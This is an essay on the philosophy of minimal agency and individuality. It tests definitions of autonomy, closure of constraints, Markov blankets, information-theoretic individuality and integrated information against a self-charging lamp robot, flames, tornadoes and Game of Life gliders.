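  - 2.2. the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

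The words "for a particular coupling" mean that a system can be an agent in some of its interactions and not in others. A bacterium is an agent when it swims towards sugar, but not when water seeps through its membrane by osmosis, even if the water benefits it.

Clause 1.1 provides the boundary, and Barandiaran and colleagues call it an objective criterion. They exclude outside processes that the network relies on, such as a supply of food, because those processes don't depend on the network in return. A minor problem with the wording is that two bacteria at opposite ends of a dish seem to qualify as a single system, since each of their processes depends on another process in the combined set and enables another. The word "interdependent", which Barandiaran and colleagues apply to the network, presumably rules this out. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of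 constraints*, exclude such cases from their own definition by requiring that the set can't be split into two sets that each qualify separately.

Clause 1.2 is also slightly too strong. Sunlight keeps a plant alive, but the plant has no effect on the sun, so the clause, read literally, excludes the sun from the plant's environment. In their comments on the definition, Barandiaran and colleagues say only that the system "might" affect the outside processes it depends on, which avoids the problem.

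Clause 1.3 covers needs. Because of its metabolism, a bacterium needs sugar to survive, and whether there is any depends on its surroundings. Clause 2 covers what the system does about its needs. The bacterium changes how often its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, reverse their rotation. This tends to carry it to where there is more sugar, which keeps its metabolism running.

### Self-production and two kinds of autonomy

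Clause 1.1 comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Maturana and Varela developed in the early 1970s to explain what makes something alive. Froese and colleagues quote a later version of the definition, in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinguishable unit in the space where they exist. The standard example is a single cell.

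In 1979 Varela proposed a broader idea, organizational closure. He kept the idea of a network of interdependent processes that mark the system off as a unit, but dropped the implication that they physically build and destroy components. On this view, a cell is one kind of autonomous system among several, and other kinds might not consist of chemical reactions. Barandiaran and colleagues follow Varela, and their networks could consist of chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. They count life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, although others dispute whether a system could do without metabolism.

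A cell's organization is closed in the sense that each of its processes depends on some conditions inside the cell and others outside it. The cell itself isn't sealed, since it takes in food and gives off heat and waste throughout its life, and would die if it stopped.

Some closed networks may not be agents. Di Paolo and Iizuka give the example of an autocatalytic cycle, a set of chemical reactions whose products keep the cycle going as long as raw materials last. Any given reaction either belongs to the cycle or doesn't. But they think a system that also builds itself a distinct physical body gives a much firmer basis for talking about behaviour and agency, and they admit that their definition of autonomy may need refining to reflect this.

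Robotics uses the word "autonomous" differently, and Froese and colleagues tried to reconcile the two uses. They call a system behaviourally autonomous if it can interact with its surroundings in a stable or flexible way, usually without continuous help, whether it formed its own identity or a designer imposed one. A system is constitutively autonomous if it makes and maintains itself as a distinct unit. The first standard is so easy to meet that it risks becoming meaningless, while the second is precise but excludes nearly everything except organisms. Froese and colleagues therefore suggest treating them as two dimensions, with a separate score for each.

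The lamp robot scores modestly for behaviour because it finds its own way to the lamp. It appears to score zero for constitution, since its chassis holds together just as well when the robot is switched off. Varela, Maturana and Uribe wrote of such machines in 1974 that "their realization and permanence as unities is not related to their operation".

Varela thought that a system either was autopoietic or was not. Froese and colleagues mention attempts to treat the constitutive side as a matter of degree. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, for example, proposed asking how much a system actively contributes to its own persistence. On his scale the robot might score a little above zero, because it recharges its own battery.

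### Drawing the closure test as a graph

Brown and Vittadello (2024), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, offer a way to test for closure on paper. An investigator writes down the processes in a system and draws an arrow from process *p* to process *q* if two things are true: *q* would not be happening in that system without *p*, and the two interact physically during some stretch of time. The network is closed if every process *p* in it has neighbours *q* and *r*, also in the network, such that

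*q* → *p* → *r*

A closed network must contain a ring of arrows. Closure means that every process has an arrow coming from a process that enables it, so we can always trace the arrows one step further back. Since the number of processes is finite, we must eventually return to one we have already visited.

Brown and Vittadello apply this to a minimal autopoietic system, which could describe a protocell, a simple artificial or ancestral cell. It has a membrane with a set of reactions inside, and food drifts in from outside. The table compares their example with the lamp robot. Suppose the robot rolls across the dock without parking, picks up some charge, drives on and later comes back.

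| | Process | What it needs | What it enables | In the closed network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocell | Food drifting in | A supply outside | Reactions | No |
| | Reactions | Food, membrane upkeep | Membrane upkeep | Yes |
| | Membrane upkeep | Reactions | Reactions | Yes |
| Lamp robot | Lamp shining | Mains electricity | Motion | No |
| | Charging | Docking, mains electricity | Motion | Yes |
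| | Motion | Charging, lamplight | Docking | Yes |
| | Docking | Motion | Charging | Yes |

Food and lamplight are outside for the same reason. They support the network, but nothing in the network supports them. What remains in each case is a ring:

protocell: reactions → membrane upkeep → reactions
lamp robot: charging → motion → docking → charging

Each step in the robot's ring would stop without the others. If the contacts were too dirty to conduct, the battery would go flat and the wheels would stop turning. If the wheels jammed halfway across the room, the robot could not dock and its battery would eventually go flat.

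The arrows hold only under certain conditions. If a visitor carried the robot to the dock whenever its battery ran low, docking would no longer need the robot's motion, and the ring would break. The arrows also depend on the period considered. With a full battery, the robot could drive for an hour without docking, but not for a week. Brown and Vittadello describe the same complication in chemistry. One reaction may need another to keep supplying it with a molecule, but not if the system has a large stock of that molecule.

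### Whether the 2009 wording excludes the robot

Read literally, clause 1.1 seems to cover the robot's ring. Charging, motion and docking each depend on another process in the ring and enable another, and each would run down in isolation. The ring also meets clause 1.3, because it needs light and current from the room. It seems to meet clause 2 as well, because the robot's steering brings its contacts onto the dock, which starts a flow of current that keeps the ring going. Someone could object that crossed wires don't really modulate anything, but that objection concerns whether the robot is a source of action, not whether it has a boundary.

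The system that clause 1.1 picks out here does have a boundary of its own, but most of the robot lies outside it. The wheels, wires and chassis have arrows leading out of them, since there could be no motion without wheels. They are still outside the network, because nothing in the ring makes or repairs them and so no arrow leads back. The wheels affect the motion and the motion wears them down, so under clause 1.2 they belong to the system's *environment*, along with the floor.

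The embryologist Paul Weiss's distinction between maintenance and operation helps to explain this result. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, quote his remark that every feature of a cell must contribute to the "maintenance and operation of all the others". The lamp robot's battery turns its wheels but does nothing to maintain them. In a cell, the reactions that use the membrane also keep it in existence.

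The proponents of the definition almost certainly meant to exclude the lamp robot. Two years earlier, Di Paolo and Iizuka had listed self-recharging among the loose senses in which roboticists say "autonomous". They had also argued that a system follows only its designer's laws if the designer has fully specified it and nothing it does can remake it. That argument would exclude the lamp robot. But clause 1.1 refers to processes that depend on one another and doesn't mention remaking parts. Barandiaran and colleagues chose such general terms so that habits and loops of sensing and moving could qualify as well as chemistry. With a definition that broad, they need some further reason to exclude a loop of driving and recharging.

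One possible reason is that the robot's failures are easy to undo. If its battery goes flat, someone can charge it by hand a year later and it will drive off as before, whereas a cell whose reactions stop soon loses its membrane and can't be restarted. Montévil and Mossio similarly note that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. The lamp robot's parts would also last, even though its activities are precarious. Its wheels could sit in a drawer for decades and still be wheels.

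### Parts that have to be remade

Montévil and Mossio build this difference into the definition of closure. They thought that the theory of autopoiesis did not make clear what was supposed to be closed, and that biological closure might therefore look like any other circular chain of events. So they distinguished processes from constraints and required closure among the constraints.

In their account, a thing *C* is a constraint on a process that turns *A* into *B*, over a time *τ*, if two conditions hold:

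1. the process goes differently with *C* than without it;
2. the features of *C* that make this difference are conserved through the process over the time *τ*.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would merely diffuse. The vessels' structure stays the same while the oxygen travels, although it changes over longer periods. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It binds to the molecules involved, but by the end of the reaction it has released them and returned to its original shape. Fuel is not a constraint, because the process uses it up.

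One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or repairs the first. An enzyme, for example, depends on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on the messenger RNA they read, because both act on the process that makes the enzyme and neither is consumed by it. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member and has another member that depends on it, and the set can't be split into two closed sets.

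Montévil and Mossio illustrate the definition with five constraints, *C*1 to *C*5. The members of the set *C*2, *C*3 and *C*4 maintain one another. *C*1 depends on the set but maintains nothing in it, while *C*5 helps to maintain the set but does not depend on it. The system therefore consists of *C*2, *C*3 and *C*4, and its boundary excludes the other two.

In a simple loop like this one, the constraints can't all work at the same speed or each be slower than the last. Suppose that *C*2 acts over 1 second and *C*3 maintains it over 10 seconds, that *C*4 maintains *C*3 over 100 seconds, and that *C*2 maintains *C*4. For each constraint, subtract the time over which its maintenance happens from the time over which it acts:

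*C*2: 1 − 10 = −9
*C*3: 10 − 100 = −90
*C*4: 100 − 1 = +99

The differences add up to zero, because each number is added once and subtracted once. So unless the times are all equal, which Montévil and Mossio rule out, the loop must include both a slower process that maintains something faster and a faster process that maintains something slower. An observer has to watch long enough to see both. Over a single trip to the dock, the lamp robot looks much like a cell, with energy flowing through parts that stay as they are. It looks different only over months, when its wheels wear down and stay worn.

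The robot's wheels, wires and chassis are all constraints, because they direct the flow of energy from the battery and a trip across the room leaves them practically unchanged. The battery's charge is fuel and the robot's motion is a process, so neither is a constraint. The best candidate for a constraint that the robot remakes is the closed contact at the dock, which directs current into the battery and which the robot re-establishes on every visit. That contact depends on the wheels, because they bring the robot to the dock. The wheels would also have to depend on the contact, directly or through other parts, but they don't, because somebody has to replace them when they wear out.

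So the lamp robot has a closed ring of processes but no closure of constraints. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) draws the same conclusion about cars, which don't construct the parts that direct their release of energy. Montévil and Mossio's own example is the water cycle. Clouds lead to rain, rain to rivers, rivers to the sea and the sea to clouds, but these don't act as constraints on one another. The main constraints on the cycle, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside it.

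Their requirement closely resembles that of the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism must produce all of its own "efficient causes", roughly the things that do the making as opposed to the materials. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes closure in Rosen's account, in autopoiesis and in Montévil and Mossio's theory as a fixed point, which in mathematics is something that an operation leaves unchanged. Here the operation is the system's own production, which takes the existing organization and yields the same organization again. The lamp robot does not meet this condition, because it does not make its own wheels.

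### A candle flame and a tornado

We can use a candle flame to test whether the stricter requirement is worth having. The flame's heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, giving off more heat. Each step needs the others, so snuffing out the flame stops them all. Brown and Vittadello list candles and tornadoes among the non-living systems that have closure of processes but not necessarily closure of constraints.

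A flame is therefore an individual under clause 1.1. This is awkward for a definition meant to capture what organisms have and clocks lack, but it doesn't make the flame an agent. A flame that is running out of wax does nothing to find more, so it fails clause 2. Taken literally, the definition puts the lamp robot closer to agency than the flame, because the robot has a closed ring of its own and also drives to its energy source.

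The stricter requirement separates a flame from a cell without reference to behaviour. The wick is a constraint because it determines where the wax vapour rises, but the flame slowly burns the wick away and doesn't rebuild it. The flame does perhaps maintain one constraint, the current of air that forms as hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen from below, which helps to shape the flame. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) places the arrival of closure at this step, "from a flame to a cell", where a system that only uses up energy gives way to one that actively maintains itself.

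A tornado is harder to classify because it has no wick. Its spinning column guides the air that flows in, and the inflowing air keeps the column spinning, so the column could count as a constraint that maintains itself. Montévil and Mossio require each constraint to depend on at least one other, so a tornado fails their test if the column is its only constraint. Froese and colleagues quote a similar view from Barandiaran and Moreno, that self-organization begins when a system's activity generates a single large-scale constraint, and that autonomy involves generating more and more of them.

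But a meteorologist might describe the tornado as an updraught and a wall of rotating air that sustain each other. It would then have two constraints and might achieve closure. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but they acknowledge that simpler forms of self-determination in such systems remain controversial.

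### How much depends on the person drawing the arrows

The tornado isn't the only case in which the answer changes with the way someone divides up a system. Brown and Vittadello examine a set of three chemical reactions, in which each reaction has a catalyst that comes from within the system. Drawn separately, the reactions form a line:

reaction 1 → reaction 2 → reaction 3

The network has no ring, so it is not closed. But if a chemist treats reactions 1 and 3 as parts of one larger process, the arrows run from that process to reaction 2 and back, and the network is closed. The chemistry is the same in both drawings. Brown and Vittadello conclude that closure depends partly on perspective. They welcome this because scientists can compare the drawings to find what to investigate next, though they note that other researchers regard it as a failure of objectivity.

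The boundaries of organisms raise a similar difficulty. Montévil and Mossio suggest calling only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints "closed", so that a liver or a group of enzymes doesn't count as a separate system. But many organisms depend on other organisms, so the largest set might include them all. Their example is a group of people in which some hunt, others cook, and all rely on one another. Montévil and Mossio reply that closure requires direct dependence, and that the cooks depend on the hunters only indirectly, because several other processes come between catching an animal and keeping a cook alive. They admit that they can't yet justify this requirement theoretically, beyond the thought that looser ties couldn't support anything as complicated as an organism.

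If closure can depend on how a scientist groups processes, it may seem no more intrinsic than the edge of a workplace, and some critics raise this objection to every boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a middle position, treating closure as always a hypothesis about a target. The investigator must declare that target in advance, including the time period, scale and proposed boundary, then test the hypothesis by disturbing each supposed constraint and checking that the effects don't come from general damage or a loss of energy. Brown and Vittadello likewise insist that every arrow is a claim about a real dependence that an experiment could disprove.

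The lamp robot's owner can run the same kind of test. She could group the wheels with the motion, call the whole thing "running", and draw a closed ring of running, docking and charging that includes the wheels. If she separated the wheels from the motion again, the ring would no longer include them. She chooses the grouping, but she can also compare the wheels on a robot that docks every hour with those on a robot that never docks, to see whether docking does anything to keep them from wearing out.

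## Measures meant to find a system's boundary from its dynamics

The owner who compares worn wheels already knows what a wheel is. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran and colleagues, ends by describing an ideal definition that would not need such knowledge. Given only a set of unlabelled variables and how they change, it should pick out the system, its environment and its norms almost automatically.

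Suppose someone records the lamp robot and its room once a second, in seven columns of numbers with no headings. Five columns hold the two sensor readings, the two wheel speeds and the battery's charge. The other two hold the lamp's brightness and the robot's distance from the dock. As *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out, there are 2^*n* − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and an environment, or 126 for these seven. A definition that met the ideal would group the robot's five columns together and show that a low number in the battery column is bad for the system. Most of the formal measures that researchers have proposed deal only with grouping the variables.

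### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for a set of variables that separates other variables statistically. The inside and the outside are independent given the blanket:

*P*(inside, outside | blanket) = *P*(inside | blanket) × *P*(outside | blanket)

So an observer who knows the state of the blanket can't improve her guess about the inside by looking outside.

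A robot with one unreliable sensor and one unreliable motor gives a simple example. The sensor reads "bright" 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is on and 10 per cent of the time when it is off. The motor runs 90 per cent of the time when the sensor reads "bright" and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. An observer who sees only the lamp can predict the motor fairly well:

lamp on: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
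lamp off: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

But if she already knows that the sensor reads "bright", the probability that the motor is running is 0.9 whether the lamp is on or off, so the sensor is a blanket between the lamp and the motor.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role in *Life as We Know It* (2013). He divided the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. He argued that the internal states of any system that keeps such a blanket will appear to infer what lies beyond it. He also simulated interacting particles and sorted them into internal, blanket and external states by how they influenced one another. In the lamp robot, the light sensors would be sensory states, the wheels active states, and the current in the wires internal states.

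However, blankets are very common. Over a moment too short for the robot's movement to change the light, the influences form a chain:

mains → lamp → sensor → wire → motor → wheel

Each of the four variables in the middle separates everything before it from everything after it, so the wire and the lamp are as good blankets as the sensor. Someone who wants the blanket to mark the robot's edge has to choose the right variable.

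Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and colleagues (2022) made a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguished "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their surroundings. A scientist can use a model to make inferences about a system, but it doesn't follow that the system itself makes inferences, or that it has a boundary wherever the model has a blanket. They concluded that moving from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets requires further philosophical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't provide.

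The unreliable robot shows the difficulty. If the observer left the sensor out of her model, she would draw an arrow straight from the lamp to the motor. The model would then have no blanket between them, even though the sensor would still be on the front of the robot.

A defender of Friston could reply that whether one particle pushes another doesn't depend on anybody's diagram, so a blanket in a complete and accurate model would be a fact about the world. This is a fair answer to the objection that blankets exist only in models, but it doesn't help an investigator who has several accurate models at different levels of detail, or one model with many blankets. She still has to choose the variables, the time step, and how long a blanket must last.

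Robots easily qualify under this measure, and so do many things that nobody calls agents. Horibe and Suzuki (2025) add in *Agency at the Interface* that an observer can describe even a simple feedback device as making inferences about its surroundings, because the observer can supply the model that the device supposedly uses.

### Information that a system carries forward

A second approach is to look for groups of variables whose past predicts their future. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They wanted to find individuals without relying on membranes or other familiar biological features.

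Their measures use entropy, *H*, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Let *S* and *E* be the present states of the system and its environment, and let *S*′ be the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

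organismal individuality: *A*\* = *I*(*S*′; *S*)
colonial individuality: *A* = *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*)
environmental determination: *nC* = *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*)

The first measure is how well the system's present state predicts its next one. The second is how much the system's present state improves that prediction for someone who already knows the environment. The third is how much the environment improves it for someone who already knows the system's present state.

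Two simple systems show what these formulas measure. In both, *S* and *E* are single bits, independent of each other and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Take first a flat stone that is dark on one side and pale on the other. *S* records which side is up, and nobody turns the stone over, so *S*′ = *S*. The next state is uncertain until one knows the present state, and then it is completely certain:

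*A*\* = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Now take a light with a push button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. *S* records whether the light is on, and *E* whether someone presses the button. The rule is "exclusive or", written *S*′ = *S* xor *E*, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Knowing that the light is on doesn't help anyone predict whether it will be on next, because a press is as likely as not. But someone who knows whether there will be a press can predict the next state perfectly from the present one:

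*A*\* = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
*A* = *H*(*S*′ | *E*) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *E*) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The table adds a third system, which only copies its environment.

| | Rule | *A*\* | *A* | *nC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | *S*′ = *S* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Light with push button | *S*′ = *S* xor *E* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier | *S*′ = *E* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An inert stone therefore gets the highest possible score for organismal individuality, and an ordinary light the highest for colonial individuality. In an earlier version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer and colleagues themselves gave exclusive or as the standard example of a system whose next state depends on a combination of system and environment. They then took a high *A* to mark an organism and a high *A*\* − *A* to mark a colony, but by 2020 they used *A* to measure colonies and *A*\* to measure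 organisms. The mathematics was the same in both versions, so it can't have determined which label belonged to which quantity.

The stone's score also depends on how someone collects the data. A single stone that lies dark side up for a century never varies, so its entropy and its score are both 0. The score is a full bit only if the data come from many stones, half of them dark side up. If someone then puts the dark stones on dark ground and the pale ones on pale ground, the side facing up can be predicted from the ground alone. *A* falls to 0 while *A*\* stays at 1, so the difference, *A*\* − *A*, is at its maximum. Krakauer and colleagues call this difference environmental coding, and take a high value to mean that a system already holds information about its environment.

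*A*\* also depends on the time step. Suppose a light sensor only records whether a lamp was on a minute earlier, and somebody switches the lamp on or off with a probability of one in ten each minute. One reading never affects the next, but it helps predict the next because the lamp usually stays as it is. With one reading a minute, *A*\* is 0.53 bits. If the investigator checks the sensor only once every ten minutes, *A*\* drops to about 0.008 bits.

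The measures don't provide an exact boundary either. Krakauer and colleagues prove that adding a variable to the system can raise *A*\* and *A* or leave them the same, but never lower them. Including ten independent stones that lie around the lamp robot, for example, raises *A*\* by ten bits. Krakauer and colleagues say that an investigator would need to penalize size to know where to stop. A penalty of half a bit per variable would still include all the stones, while a penalty of two bits would exclude them. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the theory to model ecosystems, describes an individual as a subsystem that predicts itself better than any of its parts does and that would predict itself less well with any addition. This definition requires a score that can fall when a variable is added, unlike *A*\* and *A*.

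Krakauer and colleagues mention a further requirement, robustness, that would exclude the stone. It means that something in an individual monitors its state and corrects deviations, whereas a stone that someone turns over stays turned over. They say that robustness helps to distinguish living things from other physical systems. But it isn't part of the three formulas, by which a stone still counts as an individual, so an investigator would have to test for it separately. She would also have to choose the variables and the time scale, although Krakauer and colleagues hope that the search for individuals will show which choices work best. They explicitly leave room for technological systems, so robots can count as individuals too.

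### Boundaries drawn by intervention

The light sensor's reading predicts its next reading only because both follow the lamp. An investigator could discover this by briefly shining a torch on the sensor and seeing that later readings were unaffected. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, relies on interventions of this kind. Even someone who doubts that it explains consciousness can use it to draw a boundary on causal grounds.

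The calculation is long, but its main steps are as follows.

1. Find out how each possible state of the elements affects the next state, by setting the elements to that state.
2. For a group of elements in its present state, work out how much that state limits what the group's past and future states could be.
3. Divide the group in two, using the cut that makes the least difference.
4. The amount lost through this cut is the group's integrated information, written Φ.
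5. Draw the boundary around the group with the largest Φ.

Ten unconnected stones have a Φ of zero because a cut between them makes no difference. Φ is therefore an improvement on a measure that gives them ten bits.

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, tried the method on a model with three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. Each unit had two possible states, and influence ran in a ring from environment to sensor to motor and back. Aguilera and colleagues fixed the strength of these links at 1, added a connection from the motor back to the sensor, and varied its strength from 0 to about 3.

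When the extra connection was weak, the group with the largest Φ contained all three units, so the boundary went around the agent and its environment together. When the connection was strong, the boundary went around only the sensor and motor, because the motor influenced the sensor so much more than the environment did that the pair barely responded to its surroundings. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary moved back and forth as the units' states changed.

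Aguilera and colleagues thought the moving boundary was the most interesting result and proposed it as a sign of agency. If ΔΦ is the pair's Φ minus that of the whole, their measure is the average size of ΔΦ minus the size of its average. Suppose ΔΦ alternates between +0.2 and −0.2. Its average size is 0.2 and its average is 0, so the measure is 0.2. If ΔΦ is always +0.2, the measure is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Oddly, then, a system with a perfectly stable boundary would score zero however well it steered. On this proposal, an agent extends its boundary into the environment and draws it back again, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require an individual before there can be any interaction to modulate.

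Larissa Albantakis, Hintze, Koch, Tononi and others had already applied the theory to slightly larger simulated animals, or "animats", in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (2014). They evolved small networks of logic gates to play a game like Tetris. Each animat had two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between, and had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. As the animats adapted over many generations, their integrated information tended to increase. It increased more in more complicated environments, especially where an animat had to remember the order of what it had sensed. The researchers concluded that a rich environment favours integrated networks when sensors and internal elements are limited.

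So whether a machine has a boundary by this measure depends on how it is wired. The lamp robot's wires run only from sensors to motors. Integrated information theory gives such a one-way network a Φ of zero, because its first elements receive nothing from the others. The only loop runs through the room, where the robot's movement changes the light on its sensors. The robot alone would therefore have no boundary, although the robot and the room together might have one. A second robot that behaved identically could have a boundary of its own if some of its wires ran back from motors to sensors and affected its internal states.

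The investigator still has to specify the elements. An animat's elements are logic gates in a simulation, but the computer running the simulation consists of transistors connected in a different pattern. Doubrovinski (2026) compares several measures in *Individuality from information and intervention* and also concludes that integrated information depends on the choice of elements and grain (the level of detail). The comparison needs some caution because Doubrovinski calls it provisional and declares that an AI system wrote the text and proofs.

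### A glider in the Game of Life

Krakauer's measure and integrated information both have difficulty with systems that replace their parts. An organism replaces its molecules, and some patterns in the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Dennett used as an example, replace all their cells. According to Doubrovinski, Krakauer's measure compares a fixed set of variables from one step to the next, while integrated information analyses a system at one time.

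The best-known pattern in the Game of Life is the glider, which consists of five cells that are on. After four steps, the same shape appears one cell further along a diagonal. The cells only switch on and off, and none of them moves. An investigator who keeps watching the glider's original five cells will soon see only cells that are off.

Randall Beer, whose definition of an agent left open where goals come from, studied patterns like the glider as bounded individuals. In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), he described them as networks of processes, in which cells switching on or off create the conditions for other cells to do so. He argued that these networks construct themselves and maintain their own boundaries. A glider's boundary includes a layer of cells that are off, which matter as much as its five live cells because turning one of them on can prevent the glider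 from forming again.

Beer had taken the analysis further in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). He divided the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those it survives, then mapped how the glider changes in response to the ones it survives. The division follows from the rule of the game and the organization of the glider, so no designer has to supply a score. Of the methods in this group, Beer's comes closest to finding norms as well as a boundary. But an observer could still ask why disintegration should count as a failure for the glider when it is only another result of the rule.

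The task is also easier in the Game of Life than elsewhere because the rule supplies the cells, their two states and the time step. An investigator still has to decide what counts as the same glider after a disturbance. She also has to accept some very simple patterns as individuals. A "block", for example, is a square of four live cells that never changes, much like a stone. But its cells keep one another on. If someone switches one off, it has exactly three live neighbours and comes back on at the next step, so the block repairs itself.

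When a physical robot loses a wheel, the wheel doesn't come back, so the criterion would exclude the lamp robot for much the same reason as closure of constraints did. A robot drawn in the Game of Life might pass easily, because even an idle part there has to be produced again at every step. The result therefore depends partly on the physics of the machine's world.

Doubrovinski instead follows moving patterns by altering one region of the grid and looking for a later region whose contents reveal what the alteration was. Two identical copies count as separate individuals if altering one leaves the other unaffected. When an original divides into copies, the method produces a family tree but does not determine which copy is the original.

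This works for tracing descent, but it doesn't always pick out individuals from their background. Under one simple rule, a cell turns on if an odd number of its four neighbours are on, and every pattern eventually produces four copies of itself. Doubrovinski tested whether disturbances from just outside a region leaked into its descendants. The result is the same for every region of a given shape, whatever it contains, so the test can't single any of them out. Doubrovinski suggests that a successful example would need a membrane that repairs itself after a disturbance, but leaves constructing one as an open problem. The theory also doesn't determine which cells an investigator can alter independently, so she must be told this from the start. The theory is about patterns on grids, and leaves the status of physical robots undecided.

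### The system's own summary and the observer's

All these methods begin with variables that someone has chosen. Horibe and Suzuki try to avoid this by asking which variables the system itself uses. Scientists often coarse-grain, which means replacing many details with one summary, as when they describe trillions of moving molecules by a single temperature. Horibe and Suzuki argue that systems can do this too. In a cell's signalling network, for example, the chemical reactions respond to some differences between molecules but not to others. The reactions determine which differences matter, although a scientist has to discover them.

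On their account, an agent needs two processes that form a loop. Its detailed states must produce a summary, and the summary must limit how the detailed states change. They call the second process downward causation, in a weak sense that involves no new physical forces. One of their examples is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, for which a rise in temperature usually comes before a fall in oxygen. When the temperature rises, the bacterium reduces the activity of its respiration genes before the oxygen runs low.

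Horibe and Suzuki then define two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state the system's organization anticipates and the state that occurs. It can lead to a correction, as when a bacterium backs away from a sugar that has become too concentrated. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them.

They apply these ideas to a range of systems:

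| | Forms its own summary? | Summary constrains details? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | Not an agent |
| Autoencoder, a network that compresses data | Yes | No | Not an agent |
| Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine | No | Yes | Not an agent |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Not an agent, because its organization is designed |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Minimal agent |

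The lamp robot belongs with the vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined, whose simple connections between sensors and motors make them look purposeful. Horibe and Suzuki consider this purpose illusory because it exists only in the observer's model. But the boundary between the cases is less clear than the table suggests. The robot's sensor gives the same reading for many patterns of light, and only that reading affects the wheel. This happens whether or not anyone describes it, so Horibe and Suzuki need a reason to count an autoencoder's compression as the system's own but not the sensor's.

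The external gap doesn't settle whether a system is an agent either. A gap may exist only because the observer has a poor model. An agent can also show no gap. Scientists have found, for example, that the network *E. coli* uses to move towards food is mathematically equivalent to an optimal model of the task. Horibe and Suzuki accept this and say that the gap concerns how a system is organized and how that organization arose. In their view, an investigator should change the environment and see whether the system reorganizes itself. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, for instance, *E. coli* evolved a weaker version of its old response.

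In another of Horibe and Suzuki's examples, simulated agents that had evolved to compete for food kept the same pattern of choices when researchers tested them alone. They take this as evidence that a system's dynamics can reflect its own history, not just the task an observer has set. If so, a robot whose controller evolved in this way might be harder to exclude than a language model. Horibe and Suzuki don't rule out artificial agents in principle, and suggest that engineers look for systems that can persist only by maintaining their internal organization.

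An investigator using their method faces choices much like the earlier ones. She has to identify the system's summaries, decide what counts as a reorganization, and judge whether its constraints came from the system or from a designer. Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that the available measures of coarse-graining and downward causation are external evaluations. If an engineer put an exact copy of an evolved controller into a second robot, those measures would give both robots the same values, though only the first controller had evolved.

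## Whether a robot's actions and goals are its own

People could agree on the lamp robot's exact boundary and still disagree about whether it does anything. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that we say the sun rises without meaning that it performs an action. They require an agent to be an active source of its interaction with its environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They reject two obvious tests for this condition, one based on energy and the other on statistical influence.

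### Energy and influence

On the energy test, a system acts if it gathers and channels the energy behind a movement. The test works well for cells. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane is acting, because it spends energy to move them in a direction they wouldn't otherwise go. When water seeps into a cell until it bursts, the bursting is something that happens to the cell.

The energy test works badly for a gliding bird. The wind supplies nearly all the energy that carries the bird, which moves its wings only slightly, yet the bird is surely doing something when it glides towards a perch. Someone might reply that the wing movements cause the flight, but they supply very little of its energy, so "cause" would have to mean something other than supplying energy. The test is also easy for machines to pass. The lamp robot passes because its battery powers its wheels, but a runaway lawnmower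 also passes because it burns its own petrol.

To apply the statistical test, an investigator checks whether changes inside the system regularly precede and predict changes outside it. The usual methods assume that the data's statistical properties stay the same throughout the recording and that effects are roughly proportional to causes. Both assumptions may be false for an animal in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues also give a counterexample. Diving off a cliff is an action and falling off it isn't, but a diver and a faller travel through the air in much the same way because gravity and air resistance largely determine both paths. The two cases differ only in the split second before the body leaves the rock, so an investigator would need records of a great many nearly identical falls and dives to detect the difference.

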